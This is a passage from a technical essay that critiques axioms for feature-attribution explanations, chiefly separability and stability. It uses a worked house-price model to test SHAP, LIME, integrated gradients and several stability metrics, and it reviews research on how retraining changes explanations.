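The weather example illustrates a general conflict between separability and the dummy property. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider the dummy property a natural requirement, and Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write that a non-zero importance for a feature without influence "would be very odd". A four-step argument shows that any method with the dummy property violates separability.

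1. The model never uses weather, so weather has zero importance for every house.
2. Assume that the importances of the other features depend only on the values of features the model uses.
3. Houses A and C have the same size and location, so they have the same importances for size and location.
4. Their explanations are therefore identical, although the houses are not.

The assumption in step 2 is necessary. Without it, a method could give house A (40, 40, 0) and house C (41, 39, 0), changing the importances of size and location with the weather. This would satisfy the dummy property, completeness and, for this pair, separability, but nobody would want it. Marginal Shapley values meet the assumption because, as Filom and colleagues show, one can calculate them from only the features the model uses.

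The conflict arises in any model with an unused feature that can take at least two values, but counting duplicate explanations may not reveal it. In a dataset with many features, two rows will rarely differ only in the unused one, so a method can score 100% even though it is certain to violate the axiom on cases outside the dataset. An auditor can find a violation by copying a row, changing only the unused feature (here, the weather), and requesting a second explanation.

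Shapley values can escape the argument if they use conditional expectations, which fill in unknown features only from cases that match what is already known. Suppose that half of all houses sell in sunshine and have an average location of 6, while the other half sell in rain and have an average location of 4. Size is unrelated to both. Learning only that a house sold in sunshine now raises its expected price from 500 to 520, and learning that it sold in rain lowers it to 480. If house A sold in sunshine and house C in rain, their explanations are:

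house A: (40, 30, 10)

house C: (40, 50, −10)

Both add up to 80, and separability holds for this pair, but the dummy property no longer holds. According to the explanation of house C, rain reduced the price by 10, although the model would give the house the same price in any weather.

Kumar and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether an explanation should give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Doing so can help expose a model that relies on a proxy for that feature, as when a lender uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Critics find it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot change the prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature its developers deliberately excluded for fairness. They trained a linear model on data from diabetes patients. It used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values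 gave non-zero importance to the other seven as well.

Conditional expectations don't guarantee separability either. If an unused feature is independent of all the others, it still gets zero importance, and the original conflict returns. Sundararajan and Najmi also describe what happens when none of a case's feature values occur elsewhere in the data. Any one feature then identifies the case, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole gap, and averaging over the orders gives all features equal shares. If this were true of houses A and D, both would get about (26.7, 26.7, 26.7), and the method would violate separability on the pair that makes the axiom attractive. Treating nearby values as matches avoids this result, but the importances then depend on how close values must be to count as matches.

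### Would two other axioms secure the condition?

Honegger believes that two axioms from Sundararajan and colleagues, sensitivity and implementation invariance, would ensure that the degrees-of-freedom condition holds and so guarantee the validity of separability. Sensitivity has two parts:

- **Sensitivity (a):** if a case and a baseline differ in only one feature but have different predictions, that feature must get non-zero importance. The baseline is a reference case, such as a black image for an image classifier.
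- **Sensitivity (b):** this is the dummy property under another name.

Implementation invariance requires that two models with the same outputs for all inputs get the same explanations, whatever their internal structure.

A difficulty with the claim is that sensitivity and implementation invariance are properties of an explanation method, while the degrees-of-freedom condition is about the model. If a model has an unused input, choosing a better method does not remove it.

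Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues designed to satisfy both axioms, provides a direct test. It follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x and averages the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. The integral is the average slope of the prediction in feature i along the line, and the bracket in front is the change in feature i from the baseline to the case. With the average house as the baseline, the importance for house A is 20 × 2 = 40 for size and 2 × 20 = 40 for location. The slope for weather is zero everywhere, so its importance is zero whatever the weather. Houses A and C both get (40, 40, 0). The method satisfies both axioms but violates separability, partly because of sensitivity (b).

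Removing unused features does not solve the problem. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature function to show why plain gradients violate sensitivity (a). The function rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the feature no credit, although the prediction has risen by 1 from the baseline at x = 0. Integrated gradients corrects this by multiplying the change in x by the average slope between the baseline and the case. This gives 2 × 1/2 = 1 at x = 2, but it also gives 3 × 1/3 = 1 at x = 3, so the two cases get the same explanation even though the model's only feature matters.

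Under completeness, different cases must sometimes get the same explanation. If a model has only one feature, that feature's importance has to equal the prediction minus the baseline prediction, so any two cases with the same prediction must have the same explanation.

Implementation invariance deals with the surplus that Sundararajan and colleagues had in mind, where several parameter settings compute the same function. A method with this property gives the same explanations for all of them. Plain gradients have this property because the chain rule gives the same overall slope however a network divides the calculation into steps. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through a network's layers, replace slopes with differences over larger steps. The chain rule does not hold for such differences in general, so the result can depend on the network's layers.

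*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance. This is true of exact marginal and conditional Shapley values, but not of every SHAP algorithm. Filom and colleagues constructed two decision trees that compute the same function but split on their two features in a different order. For at least 27% of the data, the original version of TreeSHAP ranked the features in opposite orders for the two trees. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain the function, but it doesn't directly affect whether two cases under the same tree get different explanations.

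The best reply on Honegger's behalf is that sensitivity (b) helps people meet the condition, even if it can't guarantee that they will. Someone who explains every house and finds that weather always has zero importance can remove that feature. Houses A and C then become the same case, so they no longer violate the condition. This is useful advice, but a single zero isn't enough reason to remove a feature. Location has zero importance for house D only because that house's location is average. Even a feature with zero importance for every house in the sample could matter for houses outside it.

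Zeros also don't identify every feature that is irrelevant to a particular prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives an example in which a feature has a positive Shapley value although it is never necessary for keeping or changing the prediction. Removing unused features also doesn't eliminate the duplicate explanations from trees, gradients and products.

### A repaired axiom

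A better axiom would require different explanations only where the model treats the cases differently. One way to define this is to mix the two cases, taking some feature values from one and the rest from the other. If all such mixtures have the same prediction, the model treats the cases alike. The repaired axiom is then:

if any two mixtures of a and b have different predictions, then d(εₐ, ε_b) > 0

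The original cases count as mixtures too. Houses A and D have the same price, but a house with A's size and D's location costs 540, and one with D's size and A's location costs 620. A and D therefore need different explanations. All mixtures of houses A and C cost 580, so the axiom allows A and C to share an explanation. The axiom no longer conflicts with the dummy property, because changing an unused feature never changes a mixture's prediction. Two houses in the same cell of a decision tree's grid may also share an explanation, since all their mixtures stay in that cell.

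With n features, a pair of cases has up to 2ⁿ mixtures, or 65,536 for the 16 features of Honegger's housing data. In practice, one need only examine pairs that already share an explanation, and can stop as soon as two mixtures have different predictions. A more serious problem is that some mixtures may be impossible. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection to marginal Shapley values, which also combine feature values from different cases. If one feature is the product of two others, mixing can break that relationship and produce a case unlike anything in the training data. The model's prediction for such a case may not indicate much about its predictions for real ones.

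The repaired axiom would still count some duplicates as failures. Plain gradients would fail on houses A and D. SHAP would fail on the multiplicative model, where (2, 6) and (3, 4) share an explanation even though their mixtures (2, 4) and (3, 6) have predictions of 8 and 18. Rounded explanations would fail on house A and the house with size 120.1, which have prices of 580 and 580.2. A user who does not care about a difference of 0.2 could require different explanations only when the predictions of two mixtures differ by at least 1.

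## What does the stability axiom take from algorithmic stability?

The stability axiom requires similar cases to have similar explanations. Separability doesn't ensure this, because it requires different houses to get different explanations but doesn't limit how much those explanations can differ. Two nearly identical houses could get (40, 40, 0) and (−300, 380, 0). Honegger based the stability axiom on algorithmic stability, a concept from learning theory, which studies when a model trained on a sample of data will also work on new data.

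### Stability of a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm takes in training data and returns a prediction function. It is stable if a small change in the training data barely changes the function's predictions. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define several versions of this property. In the strictest, an algorithm A has uniform stability β if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ β

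for every training set S of m examples, every S′ made by removing one example from S, and every possible example z. Here A(S) is the function that the algorithm learns from S, and ℓ is the loss, such as the gap between a house's predicted and actual price. The constant β is therefore the most that any one training example can change the loss on any house. Replacing an example amounts to removing it and adding another, so it can change the loss by at most 2β. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable if β shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

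Suppose an algorithm predicts the mean of its 100 training prices for every house, and each training price is between 0 and 1,000. Replacing one price changes the sum by at most 1,000 and the prediction by at most 10. Removing one price also changes the prediction by at most 10, so β is 10. With 1,000 training prices, β is 1.

An algorithm that copies the price of the most similar training house has no such limit. Replacing that one house can change the prediction from 0 to 1,000, however large the training set is. But any one of 100 training houses has only a 1% chance of being the nearest to a new house, so replacing a house changes the prediction much less on average. Nearest-neighbour classifiers therefore satisfy a weaker property, hypothesis stability, which averages over training sets and new examples instead of taking the worst case.

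Uniform stability is useful because it limits how much larger a model's error on new data can be than its error on the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

R ≤ R_emp + 2β + (4mβ + M) · √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

where R is the expected loss on a new example, R_emp is the average loss on the training examples, and M is the largest possible loss. Training error usually understates the error on new data, because the algorithm has fitted its function to those very examples. But if the algorithm is stable, leaving out an example would hardly have changed the loss on it, so the training examples are nearly as good a test as new ones.

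For the mean of 100 prices and δ = 0.05, the bound allows the expected loss to exceed the training loss by up to 632. This is of little use because no loss can exceed 1,000. With 10,000 prices, the figure falls to about 61. For the nearest-neighbour algorithm, 2β alone is 2,000, so the bound is useless with any amount of data.

### From training data to similar houses

Honegger describes an algorithm as stable if slight perturbations in the training data cause only small changes in its predictions. He then calls an explanation method stable if it returns similar explanations for "slightly different objects". The axiom keeps the idea that a slight change should have only a small effect, but applies it to the objects being explained instead of the training data.

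The stability axiom takes only the general idea that a small cause should have a small effect. Bousquet and Elisseeff present their work as a form of sensitivity analysis, which studies how much a change in a system's input can affect its output. The axiom also fits this description, with the case as the input and the explanation as the output.

But a "small" change means something different in the axiom. In uniform stability, the new example can be arbitrarily extreme, and the change is small only because it affects one example among many. In the axiom, the change is small because two houses are close together, so someone has to choose a distance measure. β also shrinks with more training data, but the axiom has no quantity that brings the explanations of two houses closer together.

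The stability axiom also lacks algorithmic stability's guarantee about unseen data. That bound depends on the training loss, which anyone can compute because the training data contain the actual prices. An algorithm that always predicts 500 has a β of zero, but its high training loss shows that it is useless. An explanation method that returns (1, 2, 3) for every house is just as stable, but no dataset lists the correct explanations, so there is no training loss to show that the method is useless.

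Carvalho and colleagues blur the difference further by restating algorithmic stability as a matter of small perturbations in the "input data". This could mean changes to the training set, which is the input of a learning algorithm, or to a single case, which is the input of a trained model. Stability under one kind of change is a different property from stability under the other. An algorithm that ignores its training data and always prices houses above size 110 at 600 and all others at 440 has a β of zero, although its predictions jump by 160 at the threshold. An algorithm that predicts the highest training price for every house gives all houses the same prediction, but replacing one training example can change it.

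### Three kinds of change

Researchers use "stability" for the effects of at least three different changes.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a test reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training data | The case and the explanation method | Whether explanations survive retraining |
| The points that the explanation method samples | The case and the model | Run-to-run noise, the subject of the identity axiom |
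| The explained case | The model and the explanation method | Whether the stability axiom holds |

A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, exact Shapley values don't vary between runs, but they can change when someone retrains the model.

### LIME's regression is itself a learning algorithm

Algorithmic stability, in its original sense, applies to LIME. The artificial houses are the training set, the black box's prices are the correct answers, and the local regression is the learning algorithm. The guarantee about unseen data also holds, because the black box can supply a correct answer for any artificial house. If the regression is stable, its error on the sampled houses is a good guide to its error on other artificial houses drawn in the same way. This guarantee is about how well LIME imitates the black box near house A, not about real prices.

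Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that, for regression with a penalty of strength λ on the squared coefficients, β is at most a constant divided by λm if the features and prices are bounded. For a linear model, their proof also limits the change in the coefficients, which are what LIME reports. Doubling the number of artificial houses halves the limit, and a stronger penalty also lowers it. But a strong penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero, so the regression imitates the black box less well.

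*GLIME* (2023) reports that LIME is more stable without its distance weights, especially when the width σ is small. This is probably because a small σ gives only a few artificial houses much weight, so each of them has a larger effect on the regression.

To steady the short list of features that LIME reports, *S-LIME* uses a statistical test. LIME's usual selection procedure adds features one at a time, always taking the one most correlated with whatever the regression does not yet account for. Suppose the two leading candidates have estimated correlations ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, with ĉ₁ the larger. S-LIME accepts the choice only if

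ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z · √(2s²/n)

Here n is the number of artificial cases, s² is the estimated variance that a single case contributes to the difference, and Z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the test checks whether a repeated run would make the same choice, and both runs are noisy.

If the difference is too small, S-LIME draws more cases and starts again. Suppose that with 1,000 cases the difference is 0.8 times the square root, instead of the required 1.645 times. S-LIME then raises the number of cases to 1,000 × (1.645/0.8)², or about 4,200. If two features matter equally, no sample is large enough, so the user has to set a maximum.

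One experiment in *S-LIME* used LIME and S-LIME to explain a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs. For two patients, the average overlap between the top features from 20 runs of LIME was 0.37 and 0.31, on a scale where 1 means every run chose the same feature. S-LIME scored 1 for both. However, LIME used 1,000 artificial cases and S-LIME could use up to 100,000, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement LIME would have achieved with an equally large sample.

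A perfect score here doesn't rule out a complete failure of the stability axiom. S-LIME compares possible runs for one patient, so its score would be the same even if two nearly identical patients got entirely different explanations.

### Same predictions, different explanations

Retraining can change a model's explanations without changing its predictions. Suppose a model prices houses by size and number of rooms, and every house in the data has a size of exactly 20 times its number of rooms. A model with the coefficients (2, 0) adds 2 to the price per unit of size and nothing for rooms. A model with the coefficients (0, 40) adds 40 per room and nothing for size. If both start from the same price, they predict the same price for every house in the data.

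If SHAP fills in unknown features from all the data, it gives a house with size 120 and 6 rooms importances of (40, 0) under one model and (0, 40) under the other. Each model's explanations change smoothly from house to house, so both models pass a test of the stability axiom. For example, a house with size 140 and 7 rooms gets (80, 0) under the first model and (0, 80) under the second. But if retraining replaces one model with the other, size and rooms swap importances for every house that isn't average. So a learning algorithm's losses on houses like these can be perfectly stable even when its models' explanations are unstable.

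Infinitely many such models exist, because any coefficients a and b with 20a + b = 40 give the same prices. The coefficients (1, 20) lead to the explanation (20, 20). The coefficients (4, −40) lead to (80, −40), an explanation in which the sixth room made the house cheaper.

Each of these explanations is correct for its own model. The models predict different prices for houses that break the 20-to-1 rule. For example, a house with size 120 and 5 rooms costs 40 more than average under (2, 0) but exactly the average under (0, 40). Conditional Shapley values give (20, 20) under all the models, because knowing either feature reveals the other. This violates the dummy property for the model with coefficients (2, 0).

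Honegger removed highly correlated features from his housing data to avoid such problems, but he may have missed one. The remaining features include living area, area above ground and basement area, which average 2,083, 1,791 and 292 square feet. The last two averages add up to exactly the first, which suggests that living area is the sum of the other two features. If so, the weights in a linear model could shift between the three features without changing any prediction. Tests of his axioms wouldn't reveal this, because they all hold the model fixed.

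### How much retraining changes explanations

Most measurements retrain the model with a different random seed instead of different data. Bousquet and Elisseeff consider only deterministic algorithms, so they don't cover this. But changing the seed has the same practical consequence as changing the data, since the user gets a different model for reasons unrelated to the case.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 boosted-tree models on breast cancer data with 30 features. In a boosted-tree model, each decision tree corrects the errors of those before it. When only the random seed changed, 102 of the 435 pairs of features had an unstable order of importance, and the least stable pair changed order in about half of the comparisons. When the split between training and test data also changed, the number of unstable pairs rose to 162. They also surveyed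 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

They also prove that no ranking can avoid the problem entirely. If retraining can reverse which of two features matters more, a ranking that puts the same one first for every model must be wrong about some of them. For example, size must rank above rooms for the model with coefficients (2, 0) and below rooms for the one with (0, 40).

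These results concern global rankings, which order features by their average absolute SHAP value over many cases. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single cases are at least as unstable on average, because averaging reduces noise. But averaging can also remove real differences. Suppose size has an absolute SHAP value 40 higher than location's for half of all houses and 40 lower for the other half. The two averages are equal, so retraining can easily reverse the global ranking while the ranking for each house stays the same.

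Hwang and colleagues did measure individual explanations, and varied the training seed separately from the seed for SHAP's background rows. On datasets of 392 and 988 rows, retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did. On two datasets of about 45,000 rows, the background rows mattered more. This fits the idea that training runs differ less when there is plenty of data, although they found exceptions for some models.

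The type of model matters too. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how boosted trees concentrate importance on one of several correlated features. If the first tree happens to split on size, it removes part of the signal that size and rooms share. The remaining signal slightly favours size, so later trees tend to choose it again, and thousands of trees can turn a near-tie into a large difference in importance. In the paper's experiments, a single very large model produced the least reproducible rankings of all the approaches tested.

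Their remedy is to train many models independently and average the explanations. On the breast cancer data, this raised the agreement between rankings from repeated runs from 0.376 to 0.925, where 1 means identical rankings. In the example of size and rooms, averaging over equal numbers of both models gives (20, 20), which is a fair summary of what models trained on these data tend to do. But a bank that uses the model with coefficients (2, 0) would tell a customer that the number of rooms raised the price by 20, even though its model ignores rooms.

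Coarser summaries can also be more stable than the explanations they summarise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that importance maps for images can vary with the training seed. Yet most of the correlations it computes from such maps over whole image regions remained highly stable when two types of image network were retrained. For tabular data, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the combined importance of a group of correlated features. In every model above, the combined importance of size and rooms is 40, whether their separate importances are (40, 0), (0, 40), (20, 20) or (80, −40).

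## How is the stability of explanations measured, and when should it give way?

To test stability, Honegger compares two rankings if the model predicts a number, and sorts the explanations into clusters if it predicts a class.

### Comparing two rankings

For a model that predicts a number, Honegger takes one house and ranks all the others twice. One ranking goes by how far their features are from that house's features, and the other by how far their explanations are from its explanation. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how well the rankings agree. It is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties,

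ρ = 1 − 6·Σrᵢ² / (n³ − n)

where n is the number of houses ranked and rᵢ is the difference between house i's two ranks. The axiom requires ρ > 0 for every house, and Honegger adds that values closer to 1 are better.

The table ranks four houses by their distance from house A, which has size 120, location 7 and the SHAP explanation (40, 40, 0). All five houses sold in the same weather.

| House | Size, location | Feature distance from A | Rank | Explanation | Explanation distance from A | Rank |
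|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 120, 6.9 | 0.1 | 1 | (40, 38, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| D | 140, 5 | 20.1 | 3 | (80, 0, 0) | 56.6 | 2 |
| E | 80, 4 | 40.1 | 4 | (−40, −20, 0) | 100 | 3 |
| F | 120, 1 | 6 | 2 | (40, −80, 0) | 120 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. All these explanations are exact, but the score is low because the feature distances treat one point of location as equal to one unit of size. House F is only six points of location from house A, but those points are worth 120, while the 20 units of size between A and D are worth 40. If each feature is multiplied by its coefficient before measuring, the feature distances become 2, 56.6, 100 and 120. These match the explanation distances, and ρ rises to 1.

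Other reasonable choices give different scores. Honegger's notation pairs each case with its prediction, so one could add the predicted price to the raw features as another coordinate, which gives 0.8. Leaving out the price but counting house A as its own nearest neighbour gives 0.7, although this choice hardly affects the score when there are thousands of houses.

Carvalho and colleagues point out that Honegger doesn't say which distance he used. In his housing data, lot size has a standard deviation of 41,553 square feet and latitude has one of 0.14 degrees. Without rescaling, latitude would have almost no effect on which houses count as similar. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the effect of units, but then the weather counts as much as size. Multiplying each feature by its coefficient is only possible if the model has coefficients. For a linear model, it also makes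 the distance between two houses equal to the distance between their SHAP explanations, so SHAP can't fail the stability test.

The threshold of zero is also weak. A method that returned random numbers would pass for about half of all houses, because ρ would be as likely to be positive as negative. LIME failed for only 4 of Honegger's 5,355 houses, although its average ρ was just 0.49.

ρ can be high even when stability fails for the most similar houses. Suppose the two rankings of the other 5,354 houses agree perfectly, except that the 50 houses most similar to house A have swapped places with the 50 least similar in the ranking by explanation. The houses most like A now have the explanations least like A's, which the axiom forbids, but ρ is still 0.89.

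The rank correlation has one advantage over many later measures. A method that returns (1, 2, 3) for every house can't pass, because all its explanation distances are zero, which makes ρ undefined.

### One cluster of explanations per class

For a model that predicts a class, the stability axiom requires all cases with the same predicted class to have explanations in the same cluster. A clustering algorithm sorts the explanations into as many clusters as there are classes. Honegger then compares each class with its cluster by dividing the number of cases in both by the number in either.

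This version doesn't measure the similarity of cases. A model can put two nearly identical card transactions in different classes and label two very different ones as fraud. Honegger argues that explanations in the same cluster are similar, but this doesn't show that cases in the same class are similar.

For example, suppose a model flags a transaction if the amount is very large or the country is unusual. In the data, 10% of transactions have a large amount, another 10% come from an unusual country, and none have both. If SHAP fills in unknown features from all the data, the importances of amount and country are:

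- large amount: (0.85, −0.05)
- unusual country: (−0.05, 0.85)
- neither: (−0.1, −0.1)

The two kinds of fraud have different causes, and their explanations are 1.27 apart. Each explanation is closer to that of a legitimate transaction, at a distance of 0.95.

Honegger prefers hierarchical clustering with single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two groups with the closest members. With two clusters in this example, it groups one kind of fraud with the legitimate transactions and leaves the other kind on its own, so half of the frauds end up in the wrong cluster. For large datasets, Honegger uses K-means, starting from the average explanation of each class. This gives a perfect score here because both kinds of fraud are only 0.64 from the average fraud explanation, (0.4, 0.4).

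The same exact explanations fail with one algorithm and pass with the other. Honegger acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the clustering algorithm. A method can also pass with either algorithm by returning explanations that only repeat the prediction, such as (1, 0) for every fraud and (0, 1) for every legitimate transaction.

### Measuring how fast explanations change

Most other researchers look only at the close neighbours of a case. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure based on the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. For a case x with explanation g(x), they estimate

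L(x) = max ‖g(x) − g(z)‖ / ‖x − z‖, over all z within a distance ε of x

where ‖·‖ is straight-line length. A computer searches for the altered case z that changes the explanation most in proportion to its distance from x. If the features are categories, which can't vary continuously, the search covers only real cases from the test data.

On the house model, exact SHAP has an L of 20 for every house, because location has the largest coefficient and changing it by one point changes the explanation by 20. If location had a 100-point scale instead of a 10-point one, its coefficient would be 2 and L would also be 2. L therefore depends on the features' units unless someone rescales the features first, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it unitless. They use L to compare methods and don't specify an ideal value.

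Such comparisons favour explanations that never change. Plain gradients are the same for every house, so their L is zero, the best possible score. Random noise raises L. If two runs of a method typically differ by 7, the ratio is 70 for two cases that are 0.1 apart and 7,000 for two cases that are 0.001 apart. A high L can therefore result from a failure of identity rather than stability.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use percentage changes so that methods with different units become comparable. Their relative input stability is

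RIS(x) = max ‖(g(x) − g(z)) / g(x)‖ / max(‖(x − z) / x‖, c)

where the divisions inside the norms are entry by entry, c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and z must have the same predicted class as x. Despite the name, a higher value means less stability.

Between houses A and B, location falls by 1.4% and its importance by 5%, so the ratio is 3.5. For a house with location 5.1, the importance of location is 2, and moving to 5.2 doubles it to 4. The ratio is then 51, although the model and the method are the same and both explanations are exact. Percentage changes become very large when an importance is close to zero. When it is exactly zero, as the importance of weather always is, the numerator of the ratio involves dividing by zero. The constant c doesn't prevent this because it applies only to the denominator.

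Agarwal and colleagues also propose two variants that replace the change in the case with a change in the model:

- **Relative representation stability** divides by the percentage change in a neural network's internal representation, such as the outputs of its hidden layers.
- **Relative output stability** divides by the change in the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into class probabilities.

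They argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes. They trained a small network on a toy dataset and slightly altered some of the points. The network still assigned the altered points to the same class, but its internal representations of some of them resembled those of the other class. A measure based only on inputs would count any resulting change in the explanation as instability, even if the network had reached its prediction in a different way.

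Bhatt and colleagues take the model into account by comparing only cases with equal predictions. Their maximum sensitivity is

μ(x) = max D(g(x), g(z)), over all z in the data with ρ(x, z) ≤ r and f(z) = f(x)

Here D is a distance between explanations, ρ is a distance between cases rather than a correlation, and r is a radius that someone has to choose. A second measure uses the average instead of the maximum. Both measures are meant for models that predict classes, where equal predictions are common. If a model predicted house prices, few houses would have exactly the same prediction, so the set of neighbours would often be empty.

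Equal predictions can also have different causes. Houses A and D both have a predicted price of 580, and with a radius of 21 they count as neighbours. The sensitivity of house A is then at least 56.6, although the two explanations should differ by exactly that much.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos distinguish variation between runs from variation between cases. They call the latter regularity and measure it by the average cosine similarity between a case's explanation and those of its nearest neighbours. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the explanation vectors and can change abruptly near the average house. For example, a house with size 101 and location 5.1 has the explanation (2, 2, 0), and one with size 99 and location 4.9 has (−2, −2, 0). These explanations are less than 6 apart, but their cosine similarity is −1, the lowest possible value.

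Different stability measures can rank explanation methods in opposite orders. SHAP scored higher than LIME on Honegger's rank correlation, whereas *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found LIME generally more stable under small changes to the case.

### When an explanation has to jump

Completeness puts a lower limit on how much explanations must change. Suppose the importances for every case add up to its prediction minus the same constant. For two cases x and z, the constant cancels, so the changes in the importances add up to f(x) − f(z). The change in the explanation is smallest when all d features share this total equally, with each changing by |f(x) − f(z)|/d. The straight-line length of such a change is √d times as large as each entry, so in general

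‖g(x) − g(z)‖ ≥ |f(x) − f(z)| / √d

Suppose a model prices every house up to size 100 at 400 and every larger house at 500, ignoring location and weather. Two houses with sizes 99.9 and 100.1 are almost the same, but their explanations must be at least 100/√3 ≈ 58 apart. If half the houses lie on each side of the threshold, the average price is 450, and SHAP gives (−50, 0, 0) for the smaller house and (50, 0, 0) for the larger, a distance of 100. The Lipschitz ratio for this pair is 100/0.2 = 500, and it grows without limit as the two sizes approach the threshold.

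A more stable explanation would be worse here. If the two houses shared one explanation, its sum would be wrong by at least 50 for one of them. Plain gradients are zero on both sides of the threshold, so they are perfectly stable but wrongly assign size zero importance.

The output of a decision tree or tree ensemble changes only in such jumps. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used random forests in their tests of LIME and SHAP on standard tabular datasets, so some of the instability they measured probably came from the forests. Comparing only cases with the same predicted class does not remove this problem, because a fraud probability can jump from 0.55 to 0.95 while the predicted class remains "fraud". With four features, a complete explanation of the probability must then change by at least 0.2.

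If the model is smooth, there is also an upper limit on how fast its explanations can change. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) shows that locally smooth models have locally stable explanations. If the prediction changes by at most L per unit of distance, SHAP explanations for d features change by at most 2·√d·L per unit, because each Shapley value averages differences between two expected predictions, each of which changes by at most L. For the house model, L is √(2² + 20²) ≈ 20.1 and the limit is about 70, well above the actual maximum of 20. If SHAP explanations change faster than the limit, the model can't be the cause, and sampling noise is the likely cause.

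Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves asked whether explanations should be stable when the model isn't. They imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object in the picture and background noise, which affects different images differently. Someone debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes the noise, but someone who wants to learn about the objects would rather see what the classifier uses consistently across similar images. For this second purpose, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think explanations may need to be more stable than the model.

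This second purpose is legitimate, but it requires a summary of many predictions rather than an explanation of one. The owner of the house of size 99.9 needs to know that the model has a threshold at 100. An explanation smoothed over nearby houses would hide the reason for the lower price.

### When the explanation changes but the prediction does not

If two predictions are equal, completeness does not require their explanations to differ, so a large change in the explanation after a tiny change in the case is more suspicious. In one early example, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a saliency map, which shows how strongly the prediction responds to each pixel, to explain how an image network classified a photo of a bull mastiff. They then searched for a small change to the photo that would alter the map as much as possible. The two photos looked almost identical, and the network's probabilities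 were 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the maps were very different.

Random noise can cause such changes even without a deliberate search. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added it to an image of a handwritten digit, the probability of the predicted class barely changed, but some explanations, including LIME's, changed dramatically. Sarpong and Commey now consider it well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary importance maps while barely changing the prediction.

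Part of the reason is that many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The prediction of such a network is continuous, but its slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

Suppose a house's price rises by 1 per unit of size up to size 120 and by 3 per unit after that. Between sizes 119.9 and 120.1, the price changes by only 0.4, but the gradient triples from 1 to 3. Both gradients are correct because the slopes differ. Integrated gradients with a baseline of size 100 gives size an importance of 19.9 for the smaller house and 20.3 for the larger one, a change of 0.4. The gradient is fragile in this example because it measures the slope at a single point.

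SmoothGrad reduces this fragility by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the case. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that explanations from SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of LIME change by at most M/(2σ) per unit of distance, where M is the model's largest gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Explanations are therefore more stable when the noise is larger or the model is less steep.

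In the example with the kink, M is 3. If σ is 5, the explanation changes by at most 0.3 per unit of size, or 0.06 between the two houses. SmoothGrad gives about 1.98 for one house and 2.02 for the other. These values are stable, but the model's slope is never 2.

More recent research questions how much of the early evidence was about explanation methods. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests confuse fragility in the model with fragility in the explanation method, partly because they borrow techniques for attacking models. In one of their examples, a network misclassified about half of the copies of an image made by adding random noise of up to 0.05 to its pixels. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%, although the copies were still numerically close to the original.

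Kiourti and colleagues therefore count an altered image as similar only if it is close to the original and the logit for the predicted class changes by no more than a chosen amount δ. They train a generative network to produce such images and average the distances between their explanations and the original's. This prevents large jumps in the model's score from counting against the explanation method. For a method that is complete for the logit, the change that completeness forces in the explanation is now at most δ/√d.

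The stricter definition still can't show that both scores came from the same feature contributions. For example, a model might add 1,000 per unit of one feature and subtract 1,000 per unit of another. Raising both features by 0.1 leaves the prediction unchanged but changes the SHAP explanation by (100, −100). This large change is correct because both features have large effects, which cancel in the prediction. An unexplained change is therefore a reason to examine the model as well as the method.

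### What happens when someone bins a feature

Ordinary data preparation can have a similar effect. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, he then replaced each person's age in the model's input with the midpoint of an age bin. The bins either had equal widths or divided the training data into roughly equal groups. Each time, he used Kernel SHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people.

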